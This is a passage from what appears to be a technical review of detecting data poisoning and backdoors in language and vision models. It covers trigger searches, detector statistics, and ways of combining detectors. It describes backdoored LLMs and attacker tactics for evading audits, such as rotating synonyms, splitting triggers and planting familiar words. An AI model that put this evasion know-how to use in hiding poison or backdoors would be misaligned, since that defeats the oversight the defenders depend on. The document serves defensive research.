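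Ranking first can also be very weak evidence that a string is the real trigger. In one model, 97% of the random candidates also produced the unwanted behaviour. In another, so many other strings worked better that the real trigger ranked 345th. Similarly, the prompt searches found general *jailbreaks*, which are inputs that get round a model's safeguards without any backdoor. Hughes and colleagues suggest treating a model as suspicious if it is unusually easy to jailbreak. That seems sensible, but a defender with no clean copy of the model would have to guess how easy a clean one is to jailbreak.

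Searching for a trigger can reveal roughly what it is about without finding the exact words. One model learned to answer harmful requests that contained names for Joe Biden, but it also answered ones with phrases about Donald Trump and Barack Obama. A defender who found any of these phrases would know that the trigger involved American politicians.

Some of the missed triggers belonged to backdoors that hardly worked. The best attempt to make the model's tone negative succeeded only 5% of the time in a 7-billion-parameter model and 8% in the 70-billion-parameter one. Most of the models were also fine-tuned on data that was 10% poisoned, a far larger share than in the 250-document study by Souly and colleagues. Yan, Mo and colleagues found that changing the intensity of training can also greatly change the detection rate.

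In a post about the benchmark, Hughes, Xing and colleagues claim that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing the attacker's objective. One reason they give is that every model has countless harmless triggers, such as starting a prompt with "Respond Spanish:" to get an answer in Spanish. A search for any kind of trigger would therefore produce many false alarms. They also argue that a good backdoor leaves no trace until its trigger appears.

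The point about harmless triggers is convincing and fits the earlier examples of hats and tennis balls. The claim that a good backdoor leaves no trace is true of the model's ordinary behaviour, but the training data may still contain the trigger and the planted answers. Localize-and-Detect also found more than half of the poisoned models without knowing what the attacker had planted, although it used a clean original for comparison, which the ToxScreen defender doesn't have. A more accurate claim would be that a defender with only the finished model has to know what behaviour to look for.

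Without guessing a particular attack, a company can list the behaviours it would find most dangerous, such as helping with weapons or favouring one politician, and search the model for each of them. The search could reveal signs of poison that every data filter had missed, but it wouldn't test for behaviours not on the list or identify the poisoned examples. If the search produced a harmful output, a company that had kept its training data could trace that output as CodeTracer does, without waiting for a user to report one. Tracing would work only if the poisoned examples resembled the output.

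### Results by attack type

The table groups the text results by what the defender has. It includes the judge that Lamerton and Roger tested on a narrow political attack. An empty cell means that these studies give no clear result for that combination.

| Attack type | Data only | Data and model | Model only | Data and a known harmful output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger word or phrase | | Caught at least once, with insecure code (Egler and colleagues) | Look-up ranked the trigger first in 14 of 28 tests, including some with related names (Hughes and colleagues) | |
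| Trigger in code-completion data | Code scanner, judge and clustering ineffective (Gao, Quan and colleagues) | | | At most 3% of poisoned files missed (Gao, Quan and colleagues) |
| Topic-conditioned steering | Judge caught roughly a third to a half of the poison (Lamerton and Roger) | | Right kind of request ranked first for 6 of 7 models (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea) | |
| Task-level poisoning | | | Right task reported for 56 of 108 Llama and 61 of 108 Qwen models (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea) | |
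| Special instruction that removes refusals | | Caught at least once (Egler and colleagues) | | |
| Cipher | | Caught at least once; poetry cipher harder (Egler and colleagues) | | |
| Ten obedience examples among 990 ordinary ones | Moderation filter found none (Egler and colleagues) | Caught with the help of a dataset summary (Egler and colleagues) | | |
| No visible content | Word-frequency and judge filters failed (Draganov and colleagues) | Lowest detection rate of the eight attacks (Egler and colleagues) | Audits sometimes identified it (Draganov and colleagues) | |

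## When is a detector that misses some attacks worth keeping?

Nearly every detector in the tests above failed on some attack, so a trainer who insisted on one that always works would have almost nothing to run. A partial detector can still be worth keeping because it can catch some attacks without doing harm when it misses others. Suppose a detector flags almost nothing in clean data. When an attacker uses a family it can detect, the trainer finds poison that would otherwise have gone into the model. Against other families it again flags almost nothing, which leaves the trainer no worse off than without it.

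This argument depends on three conditions:

- The detector raises few false alarms on clean data.
- It catches a family of attacks that the trainer's other detectors miss.
- Somebody can act on an alarm in a way that stops the attack.

### Detectors with the same mean AUC

Ranking detectors by mean AUC can make a useful partial detector look mediocre. Suppose that clean examples have normally distributed scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that poisoned examples have the same distribution shifted up by d. Then

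AUC = Φ(d/√2) and TPR at 1% FPR = Φ(d − 2.33)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x, and 2.33 is the score that 1% of clean examples exceed. Detector A has d = 5 on one attack family and d = 0 on two others. Detector B has d = 0.61 on all three.

| Measure | Family 1 | Family 2 | Family 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: AUC | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.667 |
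| B: AUC | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| A: TPR at 1% FPR | 99.6% | 1% | 1% | 34% |
| B: TPR at 1% FPR | 4.3% | 4.3% | 4.3% | 4.3% |

If the families are equally likely, A catches about eight times as much poison as B at this threshold. B overtakes A only at an FPR of about 30%, where the trainer would delete almost a third of the clean data. The mean AUCs are equal because AUC includes performance at those impractical thresholds too.

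*TraceGuard* reports a similar result from comparing its own detector with three older filters on 19 attacks against models trained on pictures and text. CLIPScore deletes pairs whose picture and text match badly. VDC uses vision-language models to look for inconsistencies between the two. Detect-CLIP, the detector by Huang, Erfani and colleagues mentioned earlier, measures how densely an example's neighbours are packed. Each cell gives TPR / FPR.

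| Attack | CLIPScore | VDC | Detect-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted Poisoning | 100% / 4.8% | 32.0% / 31.0% | 0% / 0% |
| Shadowcast | 0% / 5.2% | 14.0% / 23.4% | 50.0% / 5.0% |
| Mean of 19 attacks | 36.5% / 4.6% | 46.9% / 23.0% | 7.4% / 3.8% |

Detect-CLIP has by far the lowest average TPR of the three filters, but it is the only one that did better than chance on Shadowcast, an attack that trains a model to mistake one concept for another. A trainer who kept only the two filters with the best averages would have had no effective filter for this attack.

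However, deleting the examples that Detect-CLIP flagged did not stop Shadowcast. The attack succeeded about 97% of the time both before deletion and after retraining, because the remaining half of the poison was enough. The third condition was therefore not met for a trainer who only deleted the flagged examples.

A trainer who investigated the flagged examples might have done better. If 1% of the data were poisoned, about one flagged example in 11 would be poison, so a sample of 50 would contain four or five. But Shadowcast's captions plausibly match their pictures, so a reviewer could check every poisoned example in the sample without noticing anything wrong.

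### Alarms and silence as evidence

Consider a detector that gives one verdict per dataset. The trainer thinks there is a 10% chance that a dataset is poisoned, and that two attack families are equally likely. The detector raises an alarm for 95% of datasets poisoned by the first family, 1% of those poisoned by the second, and 1% of clean ones. Out of 10,000 datasets, the trainer should expect these results:

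| Dataset | Number | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family 1 | 500 | 475 | 25 |
| Family 2 | 500 | 5 | 495 |
| Clean | 9,000 | 90 | 8,910 |
| Total | 10,000 | 570 | 9,430 |

Of the 570 datasets with an alarm, 480 are poisoned, so an alarm raises the probability of poisoning from 10% to about 84%. Of the 9,430 datasets without an alarm, 520 are poisoned, so the lack of an alarm lowers the probability only to about 5.5%.

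Almost all of that remaining risk comes from the family that the detector misses. When the detector flags nothing, the probability of a family 1 attack falls from 5% to 0.3%, but the probability of a family 2 attack rises from 5% to 5.2%. A trainer who reports that a detector found nothing should name the attacks it could have found, because the result doesn't rule out the others.

The probability of poisoning after an alarm or silence depends on the assumptions. If there are ten equally likely attack families and the detector can find only one, an alarm raises the probability to 54% and silence lowers it to 9.1%. If only 1% of datasets are poisoned, an alarm in the two-family example raises the probability to 33%. Nobody knows the right starting probability for a real dataset, but a trainer can use the detector's result to update any guess. In the two-family example, an alarm multiplies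 the odds of poisoning by 48, and silence roughly halves them.

With Localize-and-Detect, the model audit by Sun and colleagues described earlier, the value of a clean verdict depends greatly on the attacker's task. Its results on the Llama models imply that, if 10% of models were poisoned, a clean verdict would lower the probability that a model is poisoned to about 5% when the attacker's task is on the auditor's list, but only to 9.6% when it isn't. The auditor doesn't know the attacker's task and so can't tell which of these figures applies.

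A detector can do harm if people skip other checks on the datasets it doesn't flag. Suppose manual review finds 30% of poisoned datasets, whatever the attack family. In the ten-family example, 1,000 of the 10,000 datasets are poisoned, and review alone finds 300 of them. If the company adds the detector and still reviews every dataset, it finds about 373. If it reviews only the datasets the detector flags, it finds at most 104, so the detector has made the company less safe despite its very low false-alarm rate.

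### The cost of false alarms

A simple estimate of whether a detector is worth running compares the losses it prevents with the cost of its false alarms:

π t L > (1 − π) f C

Here π is the probability that a dataset is poisoned, t is the probability of an alarm if it is, and f is the probability of an alarm if it isn't. L is the loss that a correct alarm prevents, minus the cost of investigating it, and C is the cost of investigating a false alarm. The right side should also include the cost of running the detector.

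In the two-family example, t is 0.48, and the detector is worth running if L is more than about 0.19 times C. If only one dataset in 1,000 is poisoned, L has to be more than 21 times C. A false alarm might take up a day of an engineer's time and a backdoored model might do far more harm, so even the second condition may be easy to meet. But L is zero if the investigation finds nothing wrong and the company trains on the data anyway.

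π is the hardest term to estimate. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) counts both the operating cost of intrusion detection and the damage from missed attacks as costs, and notes that measurement may require an estimate of how common unknown attacks are. For data poisoning, that estimate would be mostly a guess.

People who detect intrusions in computer networks have dealt with the same problem for decades. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) revisits Stefan Axelsson's argument from 2000 that a useful detector needs a low false-alarm rate as well as a high TPR. It argues that researchers still lack a clear idea of how low that rate must be.

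*Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector of malicious commands that produced many more false positives than its designers expected. They warn that so many false alarms can hide real attacks from analysts. They would still accept more false alarms to avoid missing attacks, provided that analysts are available to sort through the alarms. Without enough analysts, a detector that catches only some attacks could reduce the number of attacks that people notice.

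False alarms also become more common as a company adds detectors. If it runs ten partial detectors, each with an independent 1% false-alarm rate per dataset, about 9.6% of clean datasets will set off at least one.

Some detectors always flag something, even in clean data. When a filter automatically deletes the examples it flags, the trainer loses data instead of spending time on review. On clean datasets from single sources, *TraceGuard* deleted between 5% and 10% of the examples. When the researchers mixed four sources in equal amounts, it deleted 20%, including 41% of the examples from one source and 6% from another. The first source had lost only 5% when tested alone. If that source held most of the training pictures of a rare subject, the trained model could get worse at recognising that subject, even though nobody had attacked the data.

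### Marginal coverage

How much a detector adds depends on what the trainer already runs. *Marginal coverage* is the extra poison that a detector catches beyond what the detectors already in use catch, at the same total FPR. If S is the current set of detectors and D is the candidate, then

marginal coverage = TPR(S with D) − TPR(S)

with both terms measured at the same total FPR. Without that requirement, a detector that flagged examples at random would appear to add coverage, because flagging more data always catches more poison.

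Suppose a trainer already runs a good detector of dirty-label attacks at an FPR of 1%. To add a second detector without flagging more clean data, the trainer runs each at an FPR of 0.5%. One candidate catches 96% of dirty-label poison at that setting, but the first detector also catches all of that poison. The other candidate catches only 40% of label-only poison and does no better than chance on other kinds of poison.

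| Detectors in use | Dirty-label | Clean-label | Label-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing detector | 98% | 1% | 1% |
| Existing detector and the strong candidate | 97% | 1% | 1% |
| Existing detector and the weaker candidate | 97% | 1% | 40% |

The strong candidate has a marginal coverage of zero on two families and slightly below zero on the third, because the existing detector had to flag fewer examples to keep the pair within the allowance for flagging clean ones. The weaker candidate adds 39 percentage points on label-only attacks. These figures assume that the two detectors in use flag different clean examples. If the strong candidate flagged the same clean examples as the existing detector, it would use less of the allowance but still add no coverage.

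To calculate a detector's marginal coverage, meaning the poison it catches that other detectors miss, a tester has to record which examples each detector catches. Their separate true positive rates aren't enough. If two detectors each catch 60% of the poison, together they could catch anything from 60% to 100%, and they would catch 84% if their misses were independent.

*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) does this for attacks on AI agents. It covers 731 sessions in which an attacker tampered with an agent's tools and the attack took effect. The table compares a scanner with several detectors that use evidence from the operating system's kernel.

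| Kernel-based detector | Both catch | Only the scanner catches | Only the kernel-based detector catches | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, a decision-tree method | 108 | 8 | 566 | 49 |
| Neural network for tabular data | 106 | 10 | 564 | 51 |
| Qwen, a language model | 75 | 41 | 460 | 155 |

The scanner catches 116 attacks on its own. It adds only eight attacks (1.1% of the total) to those XGBoost catches, but 41 (5.6%) to those Qwen catches. The first kernel-based detector adds 566 to what the scanner catches. A company would therefore gain much more by adding XGBoost to the scanner than by adding the scanner to XGBoost. These counts don't include false alarms, so they overstate how many attacks a second detector would add at a fixed false-positive rate.

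Detectors built for the same job can still miss different things. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) describe an analysis of 1,599 malware samples and 32 antivirus products. It suggested significant gains over a single product from using two and counting a sample as detected if either flagged it. But the samples came from ordinary attacks in the wild, and their makers had presumably not designed them to evade any particular pair of products.

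Even a little marginal coverage can matter if an attack, such as ToxicTextCLIP, works with very little poison. *TraceGuard*'s detector caught 91.3% of ToxicTextCLIP's poison, but the attack succeeded 94.0% of the time after deletion and retraining, compared with 93.1% before. In a separate run, deleting only the poison that the detector had found left the attack's success rate at 79%, while deleting all the poison reduced it to 1.6%.

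Another detector could add at most 8.7 percentage points of coverage here, but catching those examples might determine whether the attack works. CLIPScore could be useful, since it caught 93.7% of the same poison, and deleting the examples it flagged lowered attack success by 46 percentage points. The comparison doesn't include how many of the missed examples CLIPScore caught.

### An attacker who knows about the detector

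The main objection to a partial detector, which is older than machine-learning backdoors, is that an adaptive attacker will choose a family of attacks it misses. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, describe how engineers protect systems against accidental faults by adding backups of different designs. Many people doubt that this helps against deliberate attacks, because an attacker looks for the weakest component. Littlewood and Strigini argue that it still makes sense to analyse security in terms of probabilities.

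A small calculation shows when the objection succeeds. Let sᵢ be the probability that attack i works if nobody detects it, and tᵢ the probability that the detector catches it. If an alarm always stops the attack, the attacker's chance of success is

rᵢ = sᵢ (1 − tᵢ)

and an attacker who knows all these numbers picks the attack with the largest rᵢ. Suppose that two attacks succeed with probabilities 0.9 and 0.6 when undetected, and that the detector catches 95% of the first and 1% of the second. The first attack now has a success probability of 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 and the second has 0.6 × 0.99 = 0.594. The attacker switches to the second, and their best result falls from 0.9 to about 0.59.

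If both attacks succeed with probability 0.9, the attacker's best result falls only to 0.89. Against this attacker, the detector is worth at most the difference between the result of the attacker's favourite attack and that of the best attack the detector misses.

An attacker may not know which detectors a company runs. In the first example, an attacker who wants the highest chance of success should switch to the worse attack once they think the detector is more than 35% likely to be in use, so suspicion alone could make them switch. Some attackers can't adapt at all. Somebody who put poisoned pages on the web two years ago couldn't have designed them to avoid a detector built last month.

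Whether the objection holds therefore depends on how much an attacker loses by avoiding a detector. In *Pick your Poison* (2023), Lukas and Kerschbaum argue that data poisoners face a trade-off between staying undetected and surviving *repair*, which here means further training on a small set of trusted examples to remove a possible backdoor. Using more poison makes a backdoor harder to repair but easier to detect.

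Their detector examines trained models, not training data. It repairs a copy of the model, then searches for a patch that fools the original but not the repaired copy. The AUC in this table measures how well the detector distinguishes backdoored models from clean ones when the attack is an ordinary patch with changed labels.

| Dataset | Poisoned pictures | Attack success | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
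| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 69% | 0.56 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 99% | 0.80 |
| ImageNet | 100 | 3% | 0.57 |
| ImageNet | 4,000 | 93% | 0.96 |

Repair then worked against attacks that the detector was poor at catching. With trusted examples equal to 1% of CIFAR-10, it cut the success rate of all six attacks tested to 4% or less and lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points. Lukas and Kerschbaum found no data-poisoning attack that was both undetectable and survived repair.

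They also designed an attack to survive repair by splitting the trigger into eight parts and putting only one in each poisoned picture. It worked at least 35% of the time after repair, but it was easy to detect. Another attack, by an attacker who controlled the whole training process, worked at least 75% of the time after repair, and the detector's AUC against it was at most 0.66.

These results support keeping a partial detector mainly when the defender also has a second kind of defence. With five poisoned pictures in CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 69% of the time and the detector did barely better than chance. The attacker avoided detection by giving up about 30 percentage points of success compared with planting 20 pictures, and repair would have had to deal with the remaining 69%. The AUCs are also imprecise, because each repetition on CIFAR-10 used only about ten poisoned models. The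 main experiments vary the amount of poison, so they provide little evidence about how much an attacker would lose by switching to another attack family.

Later tests have produced mixed results. *TraceGuard* tested its detector against an attacker who had full knowledge of it. The attacker could alter the poisoned pictures, use two, four or eight different wordings of a repeated phrase, or do both. Including the original, this made eight versions of each attack. This table shows the attacker's best result among the eight, averaged over three training runs.

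| Attack | Best success without the filter | Best success with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP++ | 87% | 11% |
| MP-Nav | 95% | 1% |
| Text-Guided Backdoor | 34% | 30% |

For BadCLIP++, one version reduced the share of poison caught from 100% to 1%, but the changes that hid the poison also nearly destroyed the attack, which worked only 8% of the time even without a filter. With Text-Guided Backdoor, two wordings reduced the share caught from 100% to 13% without weakening the attack. Its average success without a filter rose from 26% to 34%, although results varied so much between runs that the increase may be luck. The filter therefore hindered the attacker greatly in two cases and hardly at all in the third. An attacker with more than eight tries might also find a better version.

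An attacker might escape a detector without disguising the poison. In the main test, *TraceGuard*'s detector caught all the BadCLIP++ poison, which made up roughly 0.3% of the data. In other samples of the data, it caught none of the poison at any of the four poisoning rates tested below 5%, but still deleted 10% of each dataset. A trainer who read only the main result would wrongly expect the detector to catch this attack.

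Sun and colleagues also tested their audit against attackers who knew how it works. The audit relies on a single repeated string, so an attacker can try to evade it by expressing the planted content in several ways that share no words. In one test, this variation weakened all 12 attacks. Only two still put the content into at least 60% of answers, and the audit detected both.

In another test, an attacker rotated between five names for the same thing. The model used one or another of them in more than 60% of its answers, but no single name reached that level, so the audit missed the attack. An attacker can also evade the audit by planting a word that the original model already uses. Three successful attacks made models mention "Birds" in poems, and the audit missed two of them, including one in which the word appeared in 92% of the poems.

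Dey and Islam's attacker, described earlier, also lost effectiveness by avoiding a known detector, since the stealthy version succeeded less than 30% of the time. Many other detectors have not been tested this way. *SAGE* (2026) finds poison by comparing training examples with some that a person has already verified. It makes no claim about an attacker who knows which examples were verified, and leaves measuring the trade-off between effectiveness and detectability to future work.

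Evading a detector has therefore often weakened the attack, but not reliably enough for a trainer to count on it. The trainer needs to know how effective an attack can be while still evading the particular detector they use.

### Judging a detector by its worst family

Judging a single detector by the attack family on which it does worst, as a cautious defender might, is too strict. A partial detector would score about zero, because it catches no more attacks from that family than random flagging would. No detector could pass this standard without assumptions about the attack, as the mixture argument showed.

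It can also reject detectors that would work well together. Suppose one detector catches 95% of family 1 and 1% of family 2, and another does the reverse, each at an FPR of 1%. Both score zero alone, so a defender who tested them one at a time would discard both. Used together, they catch about 95% of either family at an FPR of about 2%.

A defender judging the whole defence against a capable attacker should still look at the worst case, measured as the attacker's best chance of success after every defence has run, as in the calculation above. If adding a detector lowers that chance from 0.9 to 0.59, the detector helps even against an attacker who knows about it. If the chance falls only to 0.89, a company shouldn't cite the detector as a reason to release a model, but it may still run the detector to catch attackers who don't know about it or can't change their attack.

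## How should several partial detectors be combined?

A trainer who runs five partial detectors gets five suspicion scores for every example and has to turn them into one decision. If only one of the five responds to the attack, a poor combination can miss most of the poisoned examples that this detector would have caught alone.

### Putting the scores on one scale

Suspicion scores come in different units. Neighbour disagreement runs from 0 to 1, while a poisoned picture can have a spectral score above 100, so in a simple sum the spectral score would decide almost everything. Converting each score into a p-value removes the units. If a detector gives an example the score s, and the trainer has n examples known to be clean, then

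p = (1 + number of clean examples that score at least s) / (n + 1)

If 4 of 999 clean examples score at least as high as a suspect example, the suspect example's p-value is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.005. With any detector, a clean example gets a p-value of 0.01 or less at most 1% of the time.

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) point out in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that that guarantee is an average over all the clean samples the trainer might have collected. A trainer with an unlucky sample can have too many false alarms every time they use it. The sample also has to be large. With n clean examples, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a threshold of 0.2% needs at least 499. The trainer also has to treat the clean examples the same way as the suspect ones. A network usually has a lower loss on examples it has trained on, so if a detector uses the loss, the trainer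 has to put the clean examples in the training set.

### Rules for combining p-values

In this table, k is the number of detectors and α is the total FPR. Each zᵢ is a p-value converted to a normal score (p = 0.01 becomes z = 2.33), and z_α is the score for p = α.

| Rule | Flag the example if |
|---|---|
| Any detector flags | at least one pᵢ ≤ α/k |
| Smallest p-value | min pᵢ ≤ 1 − (1 − α)^(1/k) |
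| All detectors agree | every pᵢ ≤ α^(1/k) |
| Average | (z₁ + … + z_k)/k ≥ z_α/√k |
| Fisher's method | −2 Σ ln pᵢ ≥ the value that a chi-squared variable with 2k degrees of freedom exceeds with probability α |
| Simes's rule | for some i, the i-th smallest p-value ≤ iα/k |

The first two rules are almost identical. With five detectors and a total FPR of 1%, the any-flag rule gives each detector 0.2% and the smallest-p rule gives it 0.201%. *Annotated Bibliography of Some Papers on Combining Significances or p-values* (2007) traces the second threshold to Leonard Tippett in 1931.

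Suppose that the five detectors are independent and that clean scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. One attack raises a single detector's score by 5 and leaves the other four unchanged. Another raises all five scores by 1. These are the TPRs at a total FPR of 1%:

| Rule | One score raised by 5 | All five raised by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Any flag, or smallest p-value | 98% | 14% |
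| Simes's rule | 98% | 15% |
| Fisher's method | 94% | 41% |
| Average | 46% | 46% |
| All agree | 2.5% | 27% |

Under the any-flag rule, each detector flags scores above 2.88. The one that responds to the first attack gives poisoned examples an average score of 5, so it catches 98% of them. Averaging the five scores weakens this signal. The average has a standard deviation of 0.45 on clean examples, which puts the threshold at 1.04, but the attack raises the average by only 1. If all five detectors must flag an example, each can flag 40% of clean examples, because all five will flag only about 1% of them (0.4 to the fifth power). But the four that don't respond to the attack will all flag the same poisoned example only 2.5% of the time.

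With the second attack, the average again rises by 1, and the TPR is again 46%. The any-flag rule does much worse, because each detector has only a 3% chance of catching a poisoned example.

No rule is best against every attack. Heard and Rubin-Delanchy (2017), in *Choosing Between Methods of Combining p-values*, start from a 1954 theorem that any sensible rule is optimal against some pattern of p-values. For normal scores that all shift equally, the average is optimal. Heard and Rubin-Delanchy consider the smallest p-value hard to justify, because the pattern for which they prove it optimal is so odd. But it is nearly optimal in a more natural case, where exactly one unknown detector responds with a shift of 5, which is close to the usual situation with partial detectors. The best possible test then adds up exp(5zᵢ) over the detectors, and the largest score, which has the smallest p-value,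 dominates that sum.

Fisher's method is a reasonable hedge when there are only a few detectors, since it loses four points on the first attack and gains 27 on the second. It gets worse as the trainer adds detectors that don't respond. With 50 detectors and one score raised by 5, it would catch only about a third of the poison, while the any-flag rule would still catch 93%. Simes's rule should also be a compromise, since *Calibrated Order-Randomized Rosenblatt Tests* (2026) describes it as sensitive both to one large departure and to many small ones. With five detectors, however, it barely improves on the any-flag rule.

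Averaging can fail completely if an attack lowers one of the scores. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which one score rises by 1 and another falls by 1, so their sum has the same distribution as on clean data. If the shifts were 4 and −4, the average would still catch only 1% of the poison at an FPR of 1%, and the any-flag rule would catch 92%. Mislabelled poison that the network learns quickly could shift the scores this way, because its neighbour disagreement would be high and its loss low.

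*Combine and Conquer* (Dadalto, Alberge and colleagues, 2024) compared these rules on real pictures, using 14 detectors of pictures unlike those a network was trained on and eight sets of such pictures. On photographs of textures, three detectors had AUCs above 0.97 and three others were near 0.83. The smallest p-value gave an AUC of 0.972 and the average gave 0.955. On a set called NINCO, where 12 of the detectors had AUCs between 0.77 and 0.83, the average gave 0.846, better than any single detector, while the smallest p-value gave 0.809. Fisher's method had the highest mean AUC over the eight sets, at 0.898, against 0.884 for the best single detector. However, every detector was above chance on every set, which favours averaging more than poisoned data would.

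### Detectors that respond to the same clean examples

Most of these thresholds assume that the detectors are independent, but several detectors may wrongly flag the same unusual clean picture. In the extreme case, where all five detectors are copies of one another, the any-flag and smallest-p rules have an FPR of about 0.2%, which is safe but uses only a fifth of the allowed 1%. Simes's rule has an FPR of exactly 1%, as intended. The other three rules flag far too many clean pictures, with an FPR of 9.8% for Fisher's method, 15% for the average and 40% for the all-agree rule.

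Dadalto and colleagues use a correction by Morton Brown for Fisher's method. It replaces the usual chi-squared distribution with c times a chi-squared variable with k′ degrees of freedom, where

c = Var(F) / (2 E(F)) and k′ = 2 E(F)² / Var(F)

and F is the Fisher sum on clean data. For five copies, E(F) is 10 and Var(F) is 100, so c is 5 and k′ is 2. The threshold rises from 23.2 to 46.1, and the FPR returns to exactly 1%. The correction doesn't change the ranking, so it has no effect on the AUC.

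The Cauchy combination is less sensitive to dependence:

T = (1/k) Σ tan(π(0.5 − pᵢ))

The trainer flags an example at an FPR of 1% if T is at least 31.8. Five copies of a detector give the same T as one, and a single tiny p-value makes T large, so the rule also suits a set in which only one detector responds. Liu and Xie (2018) prove in *Cauchy combination test* that the threshold becomes accurate at very low FPRs under a wide range of dependence. *Sub-uniformity of harmonic mean p-values* (2024) reports simulations in which some kinds of dependence pushed false alarms above the intended rate. A p-value near 1 also adds a large negative term to T, so scores can cancel as they do in an average.

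Some rules for combining p-values are valid however the p-values depend on each other. Vovk and Wang (2012), in *Combining p-values via averaging*, cite an old result that twice the mean of the p-values is itself a valid p-value. This rule would be useless for partial detectors, because five p-values would have to add up to at most 0.025 for the combined result to be significant at the 1% level. That almost never happens when four of the detectors miss the attack and their p-values are random.

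The simplest way to control the false positive rate of a combined detector is to calculate the combined score on clean data and set the threshold from those scores. *Beyond Static Cues* (2026) describes a backdoor detector for models that handle images and text. The detector takes a weighted average of several signals and sets its threshold at a high quantile of that average on matched examples without a backdoor. This gives the intended false positive rate even when the signals are correlated, but it doesn't restore a signal that the averaging has diluted.

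Fisher's method can raise too many false alarms when a trainer tests a whole dataset by combining p-values across examples instead of detectors. Bates and colleagues show that this happens because all the p-values depend on the same clean sample. If the trainer tests three times as many examples as that sample contains, a test designed to have a 5% false-alarm rate has an actual rate of about 20%.

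### Without trusted clean data

A trainer with no trusted sample can use the suspect dataset as its own reference. Each example's p-value is then its rank, counted from the highest score, divided by the size of the dataset. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 examples are poisoned and one detector gives them the 100 highest scores. At a threshold of 0.2%, the trainer flags only 20 examples and misses 80% of the poison, even though the ranking is perfect. The false positive rate, however, can barely exceed the threshold. Even if the poisoned examples had the lowest scores, a 1% threshold would flag 100 of the 9,900 clean examples, or 1.01%.

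In *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025) studied how to recover the lost detections. They used CIFAR-10 pictures as normal examples and six other collections, including handwritten digits and textures, as outliers. The table shows average results when 3% of the reference data were outliers and the intended FPR was 1%.

| Reference data | Actual FPR | Outliers caught, relative to the first row |
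|---|---|---|
| Contaminated data | 0.5% | 1.00 |
| The same, without the highest-scoring 3% | 2.7% | 2.79 |
| The same, without the outliers that a person finds among the 50 highest scores | 1.0% | 1.52 |
| Only the clean examples among 50 random ones | 0% | 0 |
| Perfectly clean data | 1.0% | 1.55 |

Automatically deleting the highest-scoring examples also removes unusual clean ones, which makes other unusual clean examples look suspicious. Checking 50 of the highest-scoring examples by hand gave nearly the same result as using perfectly clean data. Checking 50 random examples instead achieved nothing, because a sample of that size can't produce a p-value below about 2%.

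A person can spot a handwritten digit among photographs, and could spot most mislabelled trucks. Manual review won't work if the poison looks clean to the reviewer. With five detectors, the trainer would also have to check the top of five rankings.

### A combination that failed

In September 2026, Tamang published a single-author preprint on combining spectral signatures with activation clustering. For each example, the combined score is

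g = ½r + ½f

where r is the rank of its spectral score within its class, from 0 to 1, and f is 1 if activation clustering flags it and 0 otherwise. A flagged example therefore scores at least 0.5 and an unflagged one at most 0.5. In effect, clustering sorts the examples into two groups and the spectral score orders them within each group.

Tamang tested this on CIFAR-10 and on 4,708 small chest X-rays labelled as healthy or showing pneumonia. The attack pasted a white 3 × 3 square onto pictures and changed their labels to the target class. Results are averages over five runs. The "ceiling" is the highest spectral AUC possible when pictures are ranked within each class, reached if every poisoned picture outscores every clean one in its class.

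| Dataset | Poison in dataset | Poison in target class | Attack success | Spectral AUC (ceiling) | Clustering TPR | Combined AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 1% | 4% | 98.9% | 0.986 (0.986) | 99.6% | 1.000 |
| X-rays | 5% | 16% | 99.9% | 0.940 (0.941) | 99.8% | 0.999 |
| X-rays | 10% | 28% | 100% | 0.894 (0.900) | 99.5% | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 9% | 91.7% | 0.934 (0.959) | 91.6% | 0.968 |
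| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 33% | 96.5% | 0.811 (0.851) | 96.0% | 0.963 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 50% | 97.2% | 0.545 (0.778) | 0% | 0.545 |

If a class makes up a share q of the original dataset and the attacker moves a share p of the dataset into it, the poisoned share of that class is p/(p + q). Tamang gives this formula and the resulting shares of 28% and 50%. The other shares and the ceilings follow from the class sizes and don't appear in the paper.

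On the X-rays, the combined AUC was at least 0.996, and Tamang concludes that the combination improves on spectral signatures alone. The ceilings suggest that the improvement comes from how the spectral scores were ranked. Ranking within classes gives every class a top 10%, whether or not it contains poison, so some clean pictures from the other class rank as high as the poison. The spectral AUCs are almost exactly at their ceilings, so the spectral scores had already separated the poison nearly perfectly within the target class. A p-value for each class, calculated from clean examples, would have avoided the problem.

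The combination doesn't seem to have improved on clustering either. At 10% poison, clustering flagged 99.5% of the poisoned X-rays and no clean ones. A yes-or-no flag with those rates has an AUC of (1 + 0.995)/2, or 0.9975, slightly above the combination's 0.996. Tamang doesn't settle which of the two did better.

The paper also reports an all-agree rule, which flags a picture if clustering flags it and its spectral score is in the top 10% of its class. In one X-ray run with 5% poison, this lowered the TPR from 100% to 61.7% without improving precision, which was already 100%. The target class had 1,449 pictures, so the rule could flag at most 145 of them, but 235 were poisoned.

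On CIFAR-10 with 10% poison, both detectors and their combination failed, although the attack succeeded 97.2% of the time. Clustering flagged none of the 50,000 pictures in any of the five runs. Tamang attributes this to the 35% size limit mentioned earlier. Poison made up 33% of the target class at the 5% rate, just under the limit, and 50% at the 10% rate. Tamang considers this explanation plausible but unconfirmed, because nobody inspected the clusters that the limit suppressed. Because clustering flagged nothing, f is zero for every picture and the combined score is half the spectral rank, so its AUC equals the spectral detector's.

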